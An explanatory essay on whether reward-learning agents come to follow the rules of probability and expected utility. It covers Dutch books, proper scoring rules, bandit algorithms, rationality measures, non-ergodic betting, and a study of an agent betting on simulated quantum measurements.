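# How closely learning agents come to the rules of probability and expected utility, and what holds them back

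## The rules that prescribe rational choice and the agents that learn from reward

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Its best-known rules cover how much probability to give each possible outcome and which option to take given those probabilities. These rules are normative, meaning they prescribe what a rational agent should do rather than describe what any person, animal or machine does. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that start without such rules. They try options, receive a numerical reward, and come to favour the options that have been rewarded. Experiments can test whether an agent that has learned only from rewards ends up behaving as the rules prescribe and, if it falls short, what prevents it from doing so.

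### Coherent probabilities and how to revise them

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. If it bets on those probabilities, it will accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1, and the agent would again lose 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called probability assignments coherent if they don't allow a Dutch book.

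Coherence is the same thing as obeying the ordinary axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability lies below 0 or above 1, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of two events that exclude each other add up to the probability that one or the other happens. Betting odds that break any of these axioms permit a Dutch book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows axiom by axiom. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, with some restrictions on the bets allowed, odds that obey the axioms never permit one.

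How much the Dutch book argument establishes is disputed. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that the same incoherent odds also allow a sure gain if somebody is careless enough to take the other side. Incoherence therefore exposes an agent to loss but does not guarantee it. Incoherence as such does not reduce the payoffs a learning agent receives unless its environment contains such a bookmaker. If the agent's probabilities come to add up to 1 without one, something other than Dutch book losses has caused the change.

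Coherence is also a fairly weak requirement. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to an event that happens one time in five, and 0.1 to its not happening, is coherent but badly wrong. A further norm, the Principal Principle, rules out such errors by requiring the agent to match its probabilities to the objective chances, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a Dutch book argument for it too.

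Evidence calls for a rule of revision, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. Take a slot machine that is either good, paying out on 80% of plays, or bad, paying out on 20%, and let the agent start at even odds. The machine pays out once. The probability that it is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

If the next play pays nothing, the same calculation starting from 0.8 brings the figure back to 0.5. A blank followed by a payout also ends at 0.5, so the order makes no difference. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book, with bets placed at different times, against agents that plan to revise their probabilities in any other way. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example with three bets, the last placed later than the others, in which the agent loses two cents whatever happens.

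### Expected utility

To choose between options, an agent needs a utility for each possible outcome as well as a probability. The utility is a number measuring how much the agent prefers that outcome to others. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

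The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means being dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the agent should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for encumbered, 8 for dry and free, and 2 for wet. The outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the agent should leave it at home. The rational choice therefore depends on the size of the differences between utilities as well as on their order. These differences need not match differences in money. In an example Daniel Bernoulli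 gave in 1738, a pauper and a rich man can reasonably differ over paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000.

People break this rule in many real choices, which is evidence against it as a description of behavior but doesn't settle whether they ought to follow it. Critics also dispute that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main difficulties. Risk aversion comes up constantly in experiments. Under the rule, two options with the same expected utility are equally good, even if one varies much more than the other. An agent that reliably prefers the steadier option is therefore either breaking the rule or has utilities that differ from the points the experimenter awards.

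### A penalty that is smallest for honest probabilities

A simple way to elicit an agent's probabilities is to have it state a number and penalise it by how far that number is from the outcome, but some penalties give the agent a reason to misreport. Suppose the agent assigns an event probability 0.3, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated number B and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − B) + 0.7B = 0.3 + 0.4B. This is 0.42 if the agent honestly states 0.3 but only 0.30 if it states 0, so an agent minimising its expected penalty would report that the event never happens.

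Squaring the gap repairs this. Write p for the true probability. With probability p the event occurs and the penalty is (1 − B)²; otherwise it is B². The expected penalty is then

p(1 − B)² + (1 − p)B² = B² − 2pB + p = p(1 − p) + (B − p)².

The number the agent states does not affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term is zero when B = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the agent honestly states p. For p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.22 for 0.4, and 0.25 for either 0.1 or 0.5. Glenn Brier introduced this quadratic score in 1950, looking for one that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines them as scores whose expected penalty is lowest only at the true distribution.

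Two features of the Brier score matter to anyone who trains an agent on it. First, even a perfect forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.25 when p = 0.5. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that a perfect model scores zero among the common misreadings. Second, the expected penalty changes very little near its minimum. Hoessly also shows that misstating the probability by ε raises the expected penalty by exactly ε², so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 and an error of 0.02 adds 0.0004. Meanwhile, the penalty for an honest forecast of 0.3 is 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. The score favours honesty, but the last small correction towards it reduces the expected penalty very little, and a learner has to detect that reduction despite much larger variation between trials.

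### Learning from reward

The simplest setting for such a learner is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average payoffs it does not know. After each choice it sees only the payoff, or return, of the option it chose. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version with two machines, in which machine A pays 1 on 20% of plays, machine B pays 1 on 80%, and both otherwise pay 0.

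A basic learning agent keeps one number per machine, its value estimate, and after each play changes the number for the machine it played:

new estimate = old estimate + α(return − old estimate).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the newest return moves the estimate. To turn estimates into choices, the agent can use the epsilon-greedy method, which picks at random among all the options with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Here are four plays with α = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and both estimates starting at 0.

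| Play | Choice | Return | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (tie, broken at random) | 1 | 0 + 0.2(1 − 0) = 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | A (highest estimate) | 0 | 0.2 + 0.2(0 − 0.2) = 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | A (highest estimate) | 0 | 0.16 + 0.2(0 − 0.16) = 0.128 | 0 |
| 4 | B (random pick) | 1 | 0.128 | 0 + 0.2(1 − 0) = 0.2 |

A lucky first play made the worse machine look better, and only a random pick corrected it.

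The table also shows that, unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the order of the returns. Machine A returned 1, 0, 0 and its estimate is 0.128. The same returns in the order 0, 0, 1 would have left it at 0.2, because a fixed α gives recent returns more weight. That is useful if the machines change over time. If they do not, the estimate keeps moving with new returns and never quite settles. Setting α to 1/n on the nth play of a machine removes the effect of order. The estimate is then the plain average of the returns so far (here one third), and it approaches the machine's true average as plays accumulate.

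Softmax choice is the main alternative to epsilon-greedy. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate), where β sets how strongly the agent favors options with higher estimates. At β = 0 the choice is random. After the fourth play above, with estimates of 0.128 and 0.2, the agent picks B with probability 0.59 if β = 5 and 0.97 if β = 50. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives the usual reason for preferring softmax when there are many options. Epsilon-greedy's random picks fall on very poor options as often as on options that are nearly the best.

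Neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax fully follows expected utility, even when the agent's estimates are perfect. If those estimates are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the agent should play B every time. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 still plays A on 5% of trials (half of its random picks), and softmax with β = 5 does so on slightly under 5%. Each play of A reduces the reward by 0.6 on average. This departure comes entirely from how the agent chooses, which is one reason to examine estimates and choices separately.

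### Agreement that has to emerge

The update has no explicit terms for probability or utility, but the average return from machine B still tends towards 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is its expected utility if the points are the utilities. The agent learns this sum without learning the probabilities and utilities separately, so in the long run it would value a machine that gives 2 points on 40% of plays and nothing otherwise the same as machine B.

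Probabilities can emerge in the same indirect way. Suppose an agent chooses a number to state about an event, say 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and its return is the negative of the quadratic penalty. If the event has probability 0.3, these options return −0.25, −0.21 and −0.25 on average. An agent that finds the option with the highest average return settles on 0.3, and an observer can read its choice as a probability. Piera, DeBrota and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing the Born rule with reinforcement learning*, built an agent of this kind to bet on quantum measurements "without any self-conscious use of the probability or utility concepts".

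There are reasons to expect learning agents to follow the rules of rational choice, and reasons to doubt that they will follow them exactly. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes subjective expected utility, in which both probabilities and utilities belong to the individual agent, as the standard account of rationality in artificial intelligence. The paper adds that its prescriptions are too hard to compute except in very restricted problems, and counts reinforcement learning among the ways of approximating them. The theory is also built into the goal of maximizing reward, since a reward signal can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy the axioms behind expected utility and one further condition about timing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses this result, which comes from Bowling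 and colleagues, and also points out that an agent with the goal of maximizing reward may not achieve it.

An agent that departs from the rule may still be learning to follow it, or it may have settled on some other behaviour, and its behaviour at a single moment often cannot show which. After the third play on the two machines, a purely greedy agent (ε = 0) with the same history as the epsilon-greedy agent would have the same estimates, 0.128 for A and 0 for B, and both agents would favour A, the worse machine. The epsilon-greedy agent will try B within about twenty plays on average, and with more experience it will come to favour B. The greedy agent will always choose A, because each blank shrinks A's estimate by a fifth but never brings it down to zero, while B's estimate is never updated and stays at zero.

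The problem would not show up in the greedy agent's own records either. Its estimate for A stays near the correct value of 0.2, and its returns roughly match its predictions. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that learning algorithms can settle on inferior behaviour "without diagnostic indication".

More experience would correct the first agent but not the second. An agent that settles away from a rule has not always failed to learn, either. For example, an agent might be penalized by the absolute difference between the probability it reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability 0.3, the agent will settle on reporting 0 even with unlimited exploration, and more trials will only reinforce that answer. The reported probability is off by 0.3, but it minimizes the expected penalty.

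## Choosing a standard and measuring the distance from it

An agent may settle on behaviour that departs from a rule. Whether it has failed depends on the standard, which is the behaviour a tester compares it with. The tester needs to set the standard before looking at the results, because the same choices by the agent can pass against one standard and fail against another.

### One stuck agent and four standards

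Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays 1 on 30% of plays. It knows nothing about machine B, which pays 1 on 60%. The agent plays B twice and wins nothing, which has a probability of 16%. Its value estimate for B is now 0, and because it always plays the machine with the higher estimate, it plays A from then on.

The most demanding standard is the best choice given full knowledge. An agent that knew both payout rates would play B and earn an average of 0.6 a play. The stuck agent earns 0.3, so it falls short by an average of 0.3 a play. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply this standard to trained agents. They argue that modern training is too opaque for anyone to judge an agent's reasoning from the inside, and that its behaviour is more directly useful for understanding how it affects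 people. However, the standard makes no allowance for luck. An agent that saw the same two blanks and reasoned perfectly about them might also play A next, and it would be marked down by the same 0.3.

A tester who wants to allow for luck can use the best choice given a stated prior and the evidence seen. Let the prior treat every payout rate for B between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After two blanks, Bayes' rule puts B's expected payout at 1/4, so with one play left the agent is right to choose A. With more plays left, trying B also yields information. One more try costs 0.05 on average (0.30 − 0.25). With probability 1/4 the try pays, which lifts B's expected payout to 2/5, and the agent can then expect 0.1 more than A offers on each later play. If n plays remain, trying B once and then keeping whichever machine looks better changes the expected total by

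(1/4) × 0.1 × (n − 1) − 0.05.

This is negative for one or two plays, zero for three and positive for four or more. The stuck agent is therefore right to stay with A near the end of the game and wrong to do so earlier. An agent can be right to give up on B at any point if it discounts later payoffs steeply enough, or if its prior gives no weight to payout rates above 0.3. The tester has to state the prior in advance, because someone who could choose it afterwards could justify almost any behaviour.

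Coherence alone is a much weaker test. The stuck agent's estimates imply a probability of 0 that B pays and 1 that it doesn't. These add up to 1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent. It passes the test after three plays and still passes after a million.

Calculating the value of information soon takes too much computation for any real agent, so a tester may prefer to compare an agent with the best possible agent of its size. Ortega and colleagues list several versions of this idea, including Russell and Subramanian's "bounded optimality", which restricts the complexity of the programs that may carry out the policy. The stuck agent stores two estimates and plays the machine with the larger one. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 stores the same two numbers and needs only a source of random choices in addition. If it averages its returns, it will learn that B is better,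 play B on 95% of trials and earn 0.585 a play, which is 0.285 more than the stuck agent. But if B had paid on only 10% of plays, the stuck agent would have earned 0.3 and the epsilon-greedy agent 0.29. "The best agent of this size" is therefore undefined until the tester chooses which environments to include and how to weight them.

Ortega and colleagues themselves build the limits on deliberation into the quantity the agent maximises. Write U(x) for the utility of option x, Q(x) for the probability of choosing it before any deliberation, and P(x) for the probability afterwards. The agent maximises

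Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is expected utility, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. If all options start equally likely, the solution is exactly softmax choice with parameter β. Suppose two machines are worth 0.3 and 0.6, and β = 5. A softmax agent plays the better one on 82% of trials, which gives an expected utility of 0.545 less a penalty of 0.044, or about 0.50. Always playing the better machine gives 0.60 less a penalty of 0.14, or 0.46. So an agent that breaks the expected utility rule on nearly a fifth of its choices can meet this bounded standard perfectly. Meeting the standard is informative only if something other than the agent's choices determines β. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises.

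### Axioms that exclude exploring agents

Instead of picking a prior, a tester can ask whether any prior would justify what the agent does. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, approach rationality in this way. Their agent faces bets on an unknown outcome, and they impose four requirements:

- it accepts or rejects every bet;
- it accepts one side of a bet exactly when it rejects the other;
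- it accepts any sum or positive multiple of bets that it accepts;
- it accepts, and does not reject, a bet that is certain to win.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) first showed that if an agent meets certain requirements of rationality, some set of probabilities explains all its decisions as maximising expected payoff. When the requirements apply to a whole lifetime of choices, only Bayesian agents meet them.

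Sunehag and Hutter think this is too strict for an agent that must decide step by step and learns about a bet only by taking it. Their weaker version lets the agent accept both sides of a bet. Such an agent holds a set of probability assignments and accepts a bet if any one of them makes it favourable. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0.2 and 0.85, with every value in each range equally likely. The averages are 0.75 and 0.525, so the strict axioms require the first option. The weak axioms also permit the second, because it might return 0.85. Both versions forbid choosing an option known to return at most 0.3 when another is known to return at least 0.7. Some algorithms choose the worse option anyway during phases of pure exploration, because they are less certain about it.

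Qian and colleagues object that many common algorithms count as irrational under these axioms, including those that use epsilon-greedy exploration. Sunehag and Hutter's own examples are two less familiar algorithms, MERL and BayesExp, which switch explicitly between exploring and exploiting. The same reasoning also applies to epsilon-greedy agents, because they can randomly choose an option that isn't the best under any of their beliefs.

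In the example of the two slot machines, the stuck agent behaves after its second blank exactly like one that is certain B never pays, so its later choices satisfy even the strict axioms. The epsilon-greedy agent fails both versions of the axioms, even though it finds the better machine and earns nearly twice as much. Sunehag and Hutter recognize that an agent that always exploits is likely to keep a severely suboptimal policy, and they propose optimism as the remedy. But a tester who applies their axioms to ordinary learners will mostly detect the exploration rule. It makes more sense to apply them to the agent's estimates, or to its choices with exploration switched off.

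### Expected value against typical growth

When returns add up, as they have so far, the average over many agents playing once equals the average over one agent playing many times. A process with this property is called ergodic. The two averages can differ when each outcome multiplies what the agent already has. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a repeated coin toss that multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails.

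The expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. An agent that starts with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36 after two rounds, each equally likely. The average is 110.25, but three of the four results are below 100. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so an agent with typical luck loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.95. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.5. Only about 14% of agents finish with more than they started with.

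The two standards recommend very different stakes when the agent can choose what fraction f of its wealth to bet each round. The expected multiplier is 1 + 0.05f, which is highest when the agent stakes everything. The typical multiplier is √((1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)), which is highest at f = 0.25, where wealth grows by 0.6% a round. Investors call this second way of choosing f the Kelly criterion.

Standard reinforcement learning does not find the Kelly answer here. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used deep learning algorithm, lost wealth, though less than if they had staked everything. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) ran a more precise test with agents that used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available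 action. The agents chose between a safe option that multiplied wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that multiplied it by 0.5 with probability p and by 2 otherwise. An agent maximising expected wealth should switch to the safe option once p passes 0.53, and one maximising long-run growth should switch once p passes 0.37. Agents trained on single decisions switched close to 0.53. When each training episode repeated the decision several times, with wealth carried over, the switch moved towards 0.37.

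The same thing happened when Verbruggen and colleagues let agents choose what fraction to invest in a bet that multiplied the stake by 3 or by 0.2. At even odds, investing everything maximises expected wealth, while the Kelly criterion gives a fraction of 37.5%. Agents that trained on one round at a time came close to the all-or-nothing policy, and agents that trained on up to 20 rounds moved towards the Kelly criterion.

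Verbruggen and colleagues did not change the reward, which was still final wealth minus initial wealth, and its expected value is still highest when the agent invests everything in a favourable bet. Over many rounds, though, that expected value depends on enormous wins so rare that training seldom includes them, and the agents learn from typical outcomes instead. Judged by expected wealth, this is a sampling error, but it leads them to the right policy for long-run growth.

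Other researchers change what the agent maximises. Baumann and colleagues' method learns a transformation of the returns from data and trains the agent on changes in the transformed quantity. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. Both methods produce winning policies in the coin toss.

None of this refutes expected utility, because staking a quarter maximises expected utility for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Verbruggen and colleagues still distinguish the two approaches, because a utility function reflects personal preference while the transformation follows from how wealth accumulates. Either way, the tester has to say whether winnings carry over and which average the agent should maximise.

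In some cases that look similar, expected value gives the sensible answer once it covers the right period. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a direct route worth about 89 points a trip, with a 1% chance of destruction, or a safe route worth 80. The direct route has the higher average per trip. But over any run of 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot makes no further deliveries.

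### Measures and their blind spots

When the tester knows the true probability p, the most direct measure is the error in the probability q that the agent's behaviour implies. This is |q − p| for one event, or the average of (q − p)² over several. The squared version equals the extra quadratic penalty the agent can expect. (For an agent betting on quantum measurements, the analogous measure is a distance between matrices.) However, errors of almost the same size can lead to very different losses. An agent that estimates machine B's payout rate at 0.31 is wrong by 0.29 but still prefers B to A, while one that estimates it at 0.29 is wrong by 0.31, prefers A, and loses 0.3 a play. The measure also depends on how the tester elicits q, since some penalties reward misreporting.

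Regret measures the cost directly. If μ* is the average return of the best option and μ(t) that of the option chosen on play t, regret after T plays is

R(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(t)], summed over plays 1 to T.

The stuck agent's regret grows by 0.3 a play. The epsilon-greedy agent's eventually grows by 0.015, because it keeps playing A on 5% of trials. A regret curve that flattens out shows that the agent has nearly stopped choosing the worse option, and one that keeps rising in a straight line shows a constant loss per play. Regret uses the full-knowledge standard, so bad luck counts against the agent, and it doesn't measure beliefs. An agent that thinks A pays 80% of the time and B 90% has no regret, even if both estimates are wrong, because it plays B. Counting mistakes instead of adding up the reward they lose is even riskier because, as Sunehag and Hutter point out, an agent that can destroy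 itself can do so and make no further mistakes.

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) measures incoherence by the amount that an agent can be made to lose for certain. Doubling the stakes doubles this amount, so the paper divides it by the sum put up for the bets, which it calls the escrow. The agent that assigned 0.6 to both rain and no rain lost 20 cents for certain on its two tickets. If the escrow is the most that a party could lose on each ticket, the agent puts up $1.20 and the bookmaker 80 cents. The agent's rate of loss is then 1/6 and the bookmaker's rate of profit 1/4. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three authors, defines both rates for agents that state a lower and an upper price for each bet instead of a single one.

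These rates don't measure accuracy. A coherent agent has a rate of zero however wrong its probabilities are, while this incoherent one has a positive rate even if the chance of rain really is 0.6. Konek argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) that the degree to which someone can make a Dutch book against an agent is a poor measure of how well its probabilities will guide its actions. He prefers strictly proper scores, such as the quadratic score, and shows that under suitable conditions some move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. De Bona and Staffel defend measures of the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, which for 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5. Babic replies that comparisons between incoherent agents are "unduly sensitive to luck". If an agent states only one probability for one event, a tester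 can find it incoherent only if the number falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Economists can measure consistency from choices alone, without true or stated probabilities. Suppose apples cost 2 and pears 1, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Later apples cost 1 and pears 2, and the shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8, so each choice implies a preference for the basket bought. No utility function that always favours having more can explain both choices. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which such contradictions disappear, here 0.8. Houtman and Maks's simpler index is the largest share of the choices that a single ranking of the options can explain.

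Such indices suit an experimenter who does not know what the agent values. But they score a consistent mistake the same as a consistent success, penalise exploration, and count a change of mind during learning as a contradiction. The measures give the following results for the two slot-machine agents, once the epsilon-greedy agent has learned the payout rates.

| Measure | Stuck agent | Epsilon-greedy agent |
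|---|---|---|
| Error in the probability that B pays | 0.6 | about 0 |
| Regret per play | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Rate of sure loss | 0 | 0 |
| Share of choices that one ranking explains | 100% | 95% |

The sure-loss rate can't separate the agents, and the choice index ranks the worse earner first.

### Value loss in training and in deployment

Slot machines have no lasting consequences, but in most tasks an action also affects what the agent can do next. Qian and colleagues' measure allows for this. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly afterwards. If a° is the best action in s, the value loss of choosing a is

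L(s, a) = Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a).

In expectation, the sum of these losses over an episode equals the agent's regret, which is the reward it forgoes by not acting perfectly throughout. The measure therefore divides regret among the decisions that caused it.

Qian and colleagues compare an agent's expected total loss in deployment with its average total loss over the training episodes, and call the difference the rational risk gap. They split this gap into two parts using a third quantity, the total loss expected under training conditions. The "extrinsic" part is the difference between the expected losses in deployment and in training, and it comes from changes in the environment. The "intrinsic" part is the difference between the expected loss in training and the average over the training episodes, which they attribute to the algorithm and how well it generalises.

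*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* goes further in its lay summary, attributing irrational behaviour itself mainly to these two sources. The split doesn't establish that, because it divides the gap, not the loss. If the stuck agent plays A throughout training and deployment, and the machines don't change, it loses 0.3 per play in both, so its gap is zero.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the gap. With high probability, it is no larger than the sum of five terms:

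- two that grow with the difference between the training and deployment environments, one for the starting situations and one for how the environment responds to actions;
- one for how far the agent's policy may drift during training;
- one for the complexity of the value functions that the agent could learn;
- one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of training episodes T grows.

Only the last of these disappears from their formula when T goes to infinity. The gap itself could still fall to zero with enough training, because the formula gives only an upper limit on it. This limit is also loose. Its drift term uses the factor √(2 log|A|), where |A| is the number of actions, in place of a distance between policies that can never exceed 1. The factor is 1.18 for two actions and 1.89 for six. The limiting formula also keeps the complexity term, although in a problem with finitely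 many situations that term shrinks towards zero with more data.

Qian and colleagues tested the theory with a deep Q-network in two small grid worlds. In Taxi-v3 the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, and in Cliff Walking it must reach a goal without stepping off an edge, which loses it 100 points. The environment replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones during training and none in deployment. The theory suggests that regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network, should narrow the gap by limiting complexity. These are the results over five random seeds, with a regularisation strength of 0.001.

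| Environment | Gap without regularisation | Gap with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-v3 | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 15.07 ± 5.71 |
| Cliff Walking | 206.67 ± 26.50 | 150.13 ± 18.08 |

The spreads are wide for five runs. If they are standard deviations, the drop is about 3.9 standard errors in Cliff Walking but only about 1.9 in Taxi-v3. Qian and colleagues also tried four weaker settings, and 0.001 was the best of the five in both environments, which biases the comparison in favour of regularisation. The weaker settings don't follow the pattern expected if regularisation worked by limiting complexity. In Cliff Walking, a strength of 0.0001 left the gap almost unchanged at 204.48, while a strength a thousand times weaker reduced it to 162.72.

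The gap is also a poor measure of competence. At the same strength of 0.0001, the average reward in Cliff Walking improved from −96.34 to −41.86 while the gap barely changed. In a related Cliff Walking test, the gap was small, and so looked good, at the very start of training, when the agent kept falling off the edge and its episodes ended almost at once. The gap grew as the agent learned to stay on the path and shrank only when the agent began to reach the goal.

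Qian and colleagues tested the effect of a changed environment by varying the share of random actions in training from 0% to 70%. The gap grew as training became less like deployment, as the theory suggests. But a variant of the measure, which weights situations by how often a perfect agent would meet them, fell. All of these figures measure the whole gap, so they do not show how much came from the environment and how much from the algorithm.

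Both grid worlds are small enough for Qian and colleagues to calculate Q* exactly. This is rarely possible in larger tasks, so there they propose using the agent's own learned values instead and adding a term to the upper limit for the error this introduces. That error can hide the whole loss. The stuck agent chooses a machine it values at 0.3 over one it values at 0, so its value loss measured from those estimates is zero.

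## A worked study: a learning agent that bets on quantum measurements

A tester who builds the environment knows every true probability in it and does not have to rely on the agent's estimates. Piera and colleagues took this approach with a learning agent that bets on the outcomes of simulated quantum measurements. The agent has no knowledge of physics or concept of probability, and they tested whether its bets still come to fit together as quantum mechanics requires.

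### The Born rule as a law and as a norm

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each outcome of a measurement is, and the Born rule gives those probabilities. The polarisation of a photon, or particle of light, is a simple example. In the simplest case, it is a direction at right angles to the photon's path. A polarising beam splitter sends each photon out through one of two exits, horizontal or vertical. If the photon's polarisation makes an angle θ with the horizontal, it leaves by the horizontal exit with probability cos²θ, which is 1 at 0°, 0.75 at 30° and 0.5 at 45°.

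The general form of the rule is

q(j) = tr(ρD_j),

where the matrix ρ represents the state of the photon, the matrix D_j represents outcome j of the measurement, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. For the photon at 30°, ρ has 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal. The matrix for the horizontal exit has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the rule again gives 0.75.

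Physicists disagree about what kind of rule this is. Schack's *A QBist reads Merleau-Ponty* (2022) describes the usual reading, in which ρ depends on the photon and its preparation, the D_j describe the apparatus, and the Born rule is a physical law that fixes objective probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*, most physicists believe in objective quantum probabilities. An agent that shares this belief should still bet in line with the Born rule, because the Principal Principle requires it to match its probabilities to the objective chances.

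QBism, a school that grew out of "quantum Bayesianism", treats the Born rule as a norm from the start. For a QBist, probabilities and even quantum states express one agent's degrees of belief, and the rule tests whether those beliefs are consistent. In Schack's version, a physicist assigns probabilities to the outcomes, matrices to the measurement and a state to the system, then checks whether they satisfy the rule. If they don't, the physicist has to revise something, but the rule does not determine what. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, likewise leave the agent free to adjust any of the probabilities.

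DeBrota, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) prove in *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* that an agent can expose itself to a Dutch book if it believes a system is "quantum-like" but bets against the Born rule. A system is quantum-like mainly if a certain symmetric measurement of it is possible and that measurement does not simply reveal properties the system already had. An agent without these beliefs about physics can break the rule and remain coherent, so the rule is a stronger requirement than coherence alone.

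Critics have called QBism solipsistic or merely an instrument for prediction, and its defenders reject both charges. The dispute does not affect the simulation, because the agent should place the same bets whichever side is right.

### Three experiments and the matrix that connects them

The form tr(ρD_j) is no use for studying an agent that has never heard of ρ. QBists rewrite the rule as a relation among probabilities alone, and the double-slit experiment shows why such a relation is needed. Particles pass through a screen with two slits and land on a second screen behind it. DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020), in *Respecting One's Fellow*, consider an agent that plans to check which slit each particle goes through. Its probability for a landing at a given spot must then be

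P(left) × P(spot | left) + P(right) × P(spot | right).

This is the law of total probability, and coherence requires it. An agent that does not plan to check the slits faces a different experiment, and probability theory alone does not connect the two. Using the same formula for both assumes that checking makes no difference, which is false in quantum mechanics.

The Born rule provides the missing connection. In place of the check on the slits, QBists use a reference measurement, chosen so that the probabilities of its outcomes determine the state completely. For the polarisation of a photon it can have as few as four outcomes, each with its own reference state. The relation then covers three experiments:

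- In Experiment 1, the photon goes straight to the measurement of interest, which has outcome j with probability q(j).
- In Experiment 2, a photon in the same state goes to the reference measurement, which has outcome i with probability p(i).
- In Experiment 3, a photon starts in reference state i and goes to the measurement of interest, which has outcome j with probability r(j|i).

Write p for the list of four probabilities from Experiment 2 and r for the four probabilities of outcome j from Experiment 3. The rule is

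q = r·Φ·p,

where Φ is a matrix with four rows and four columns. Multiplying Φ by p gives a weight for each reference outcome, and q is the sum of the four values of r multiplied by these weights.

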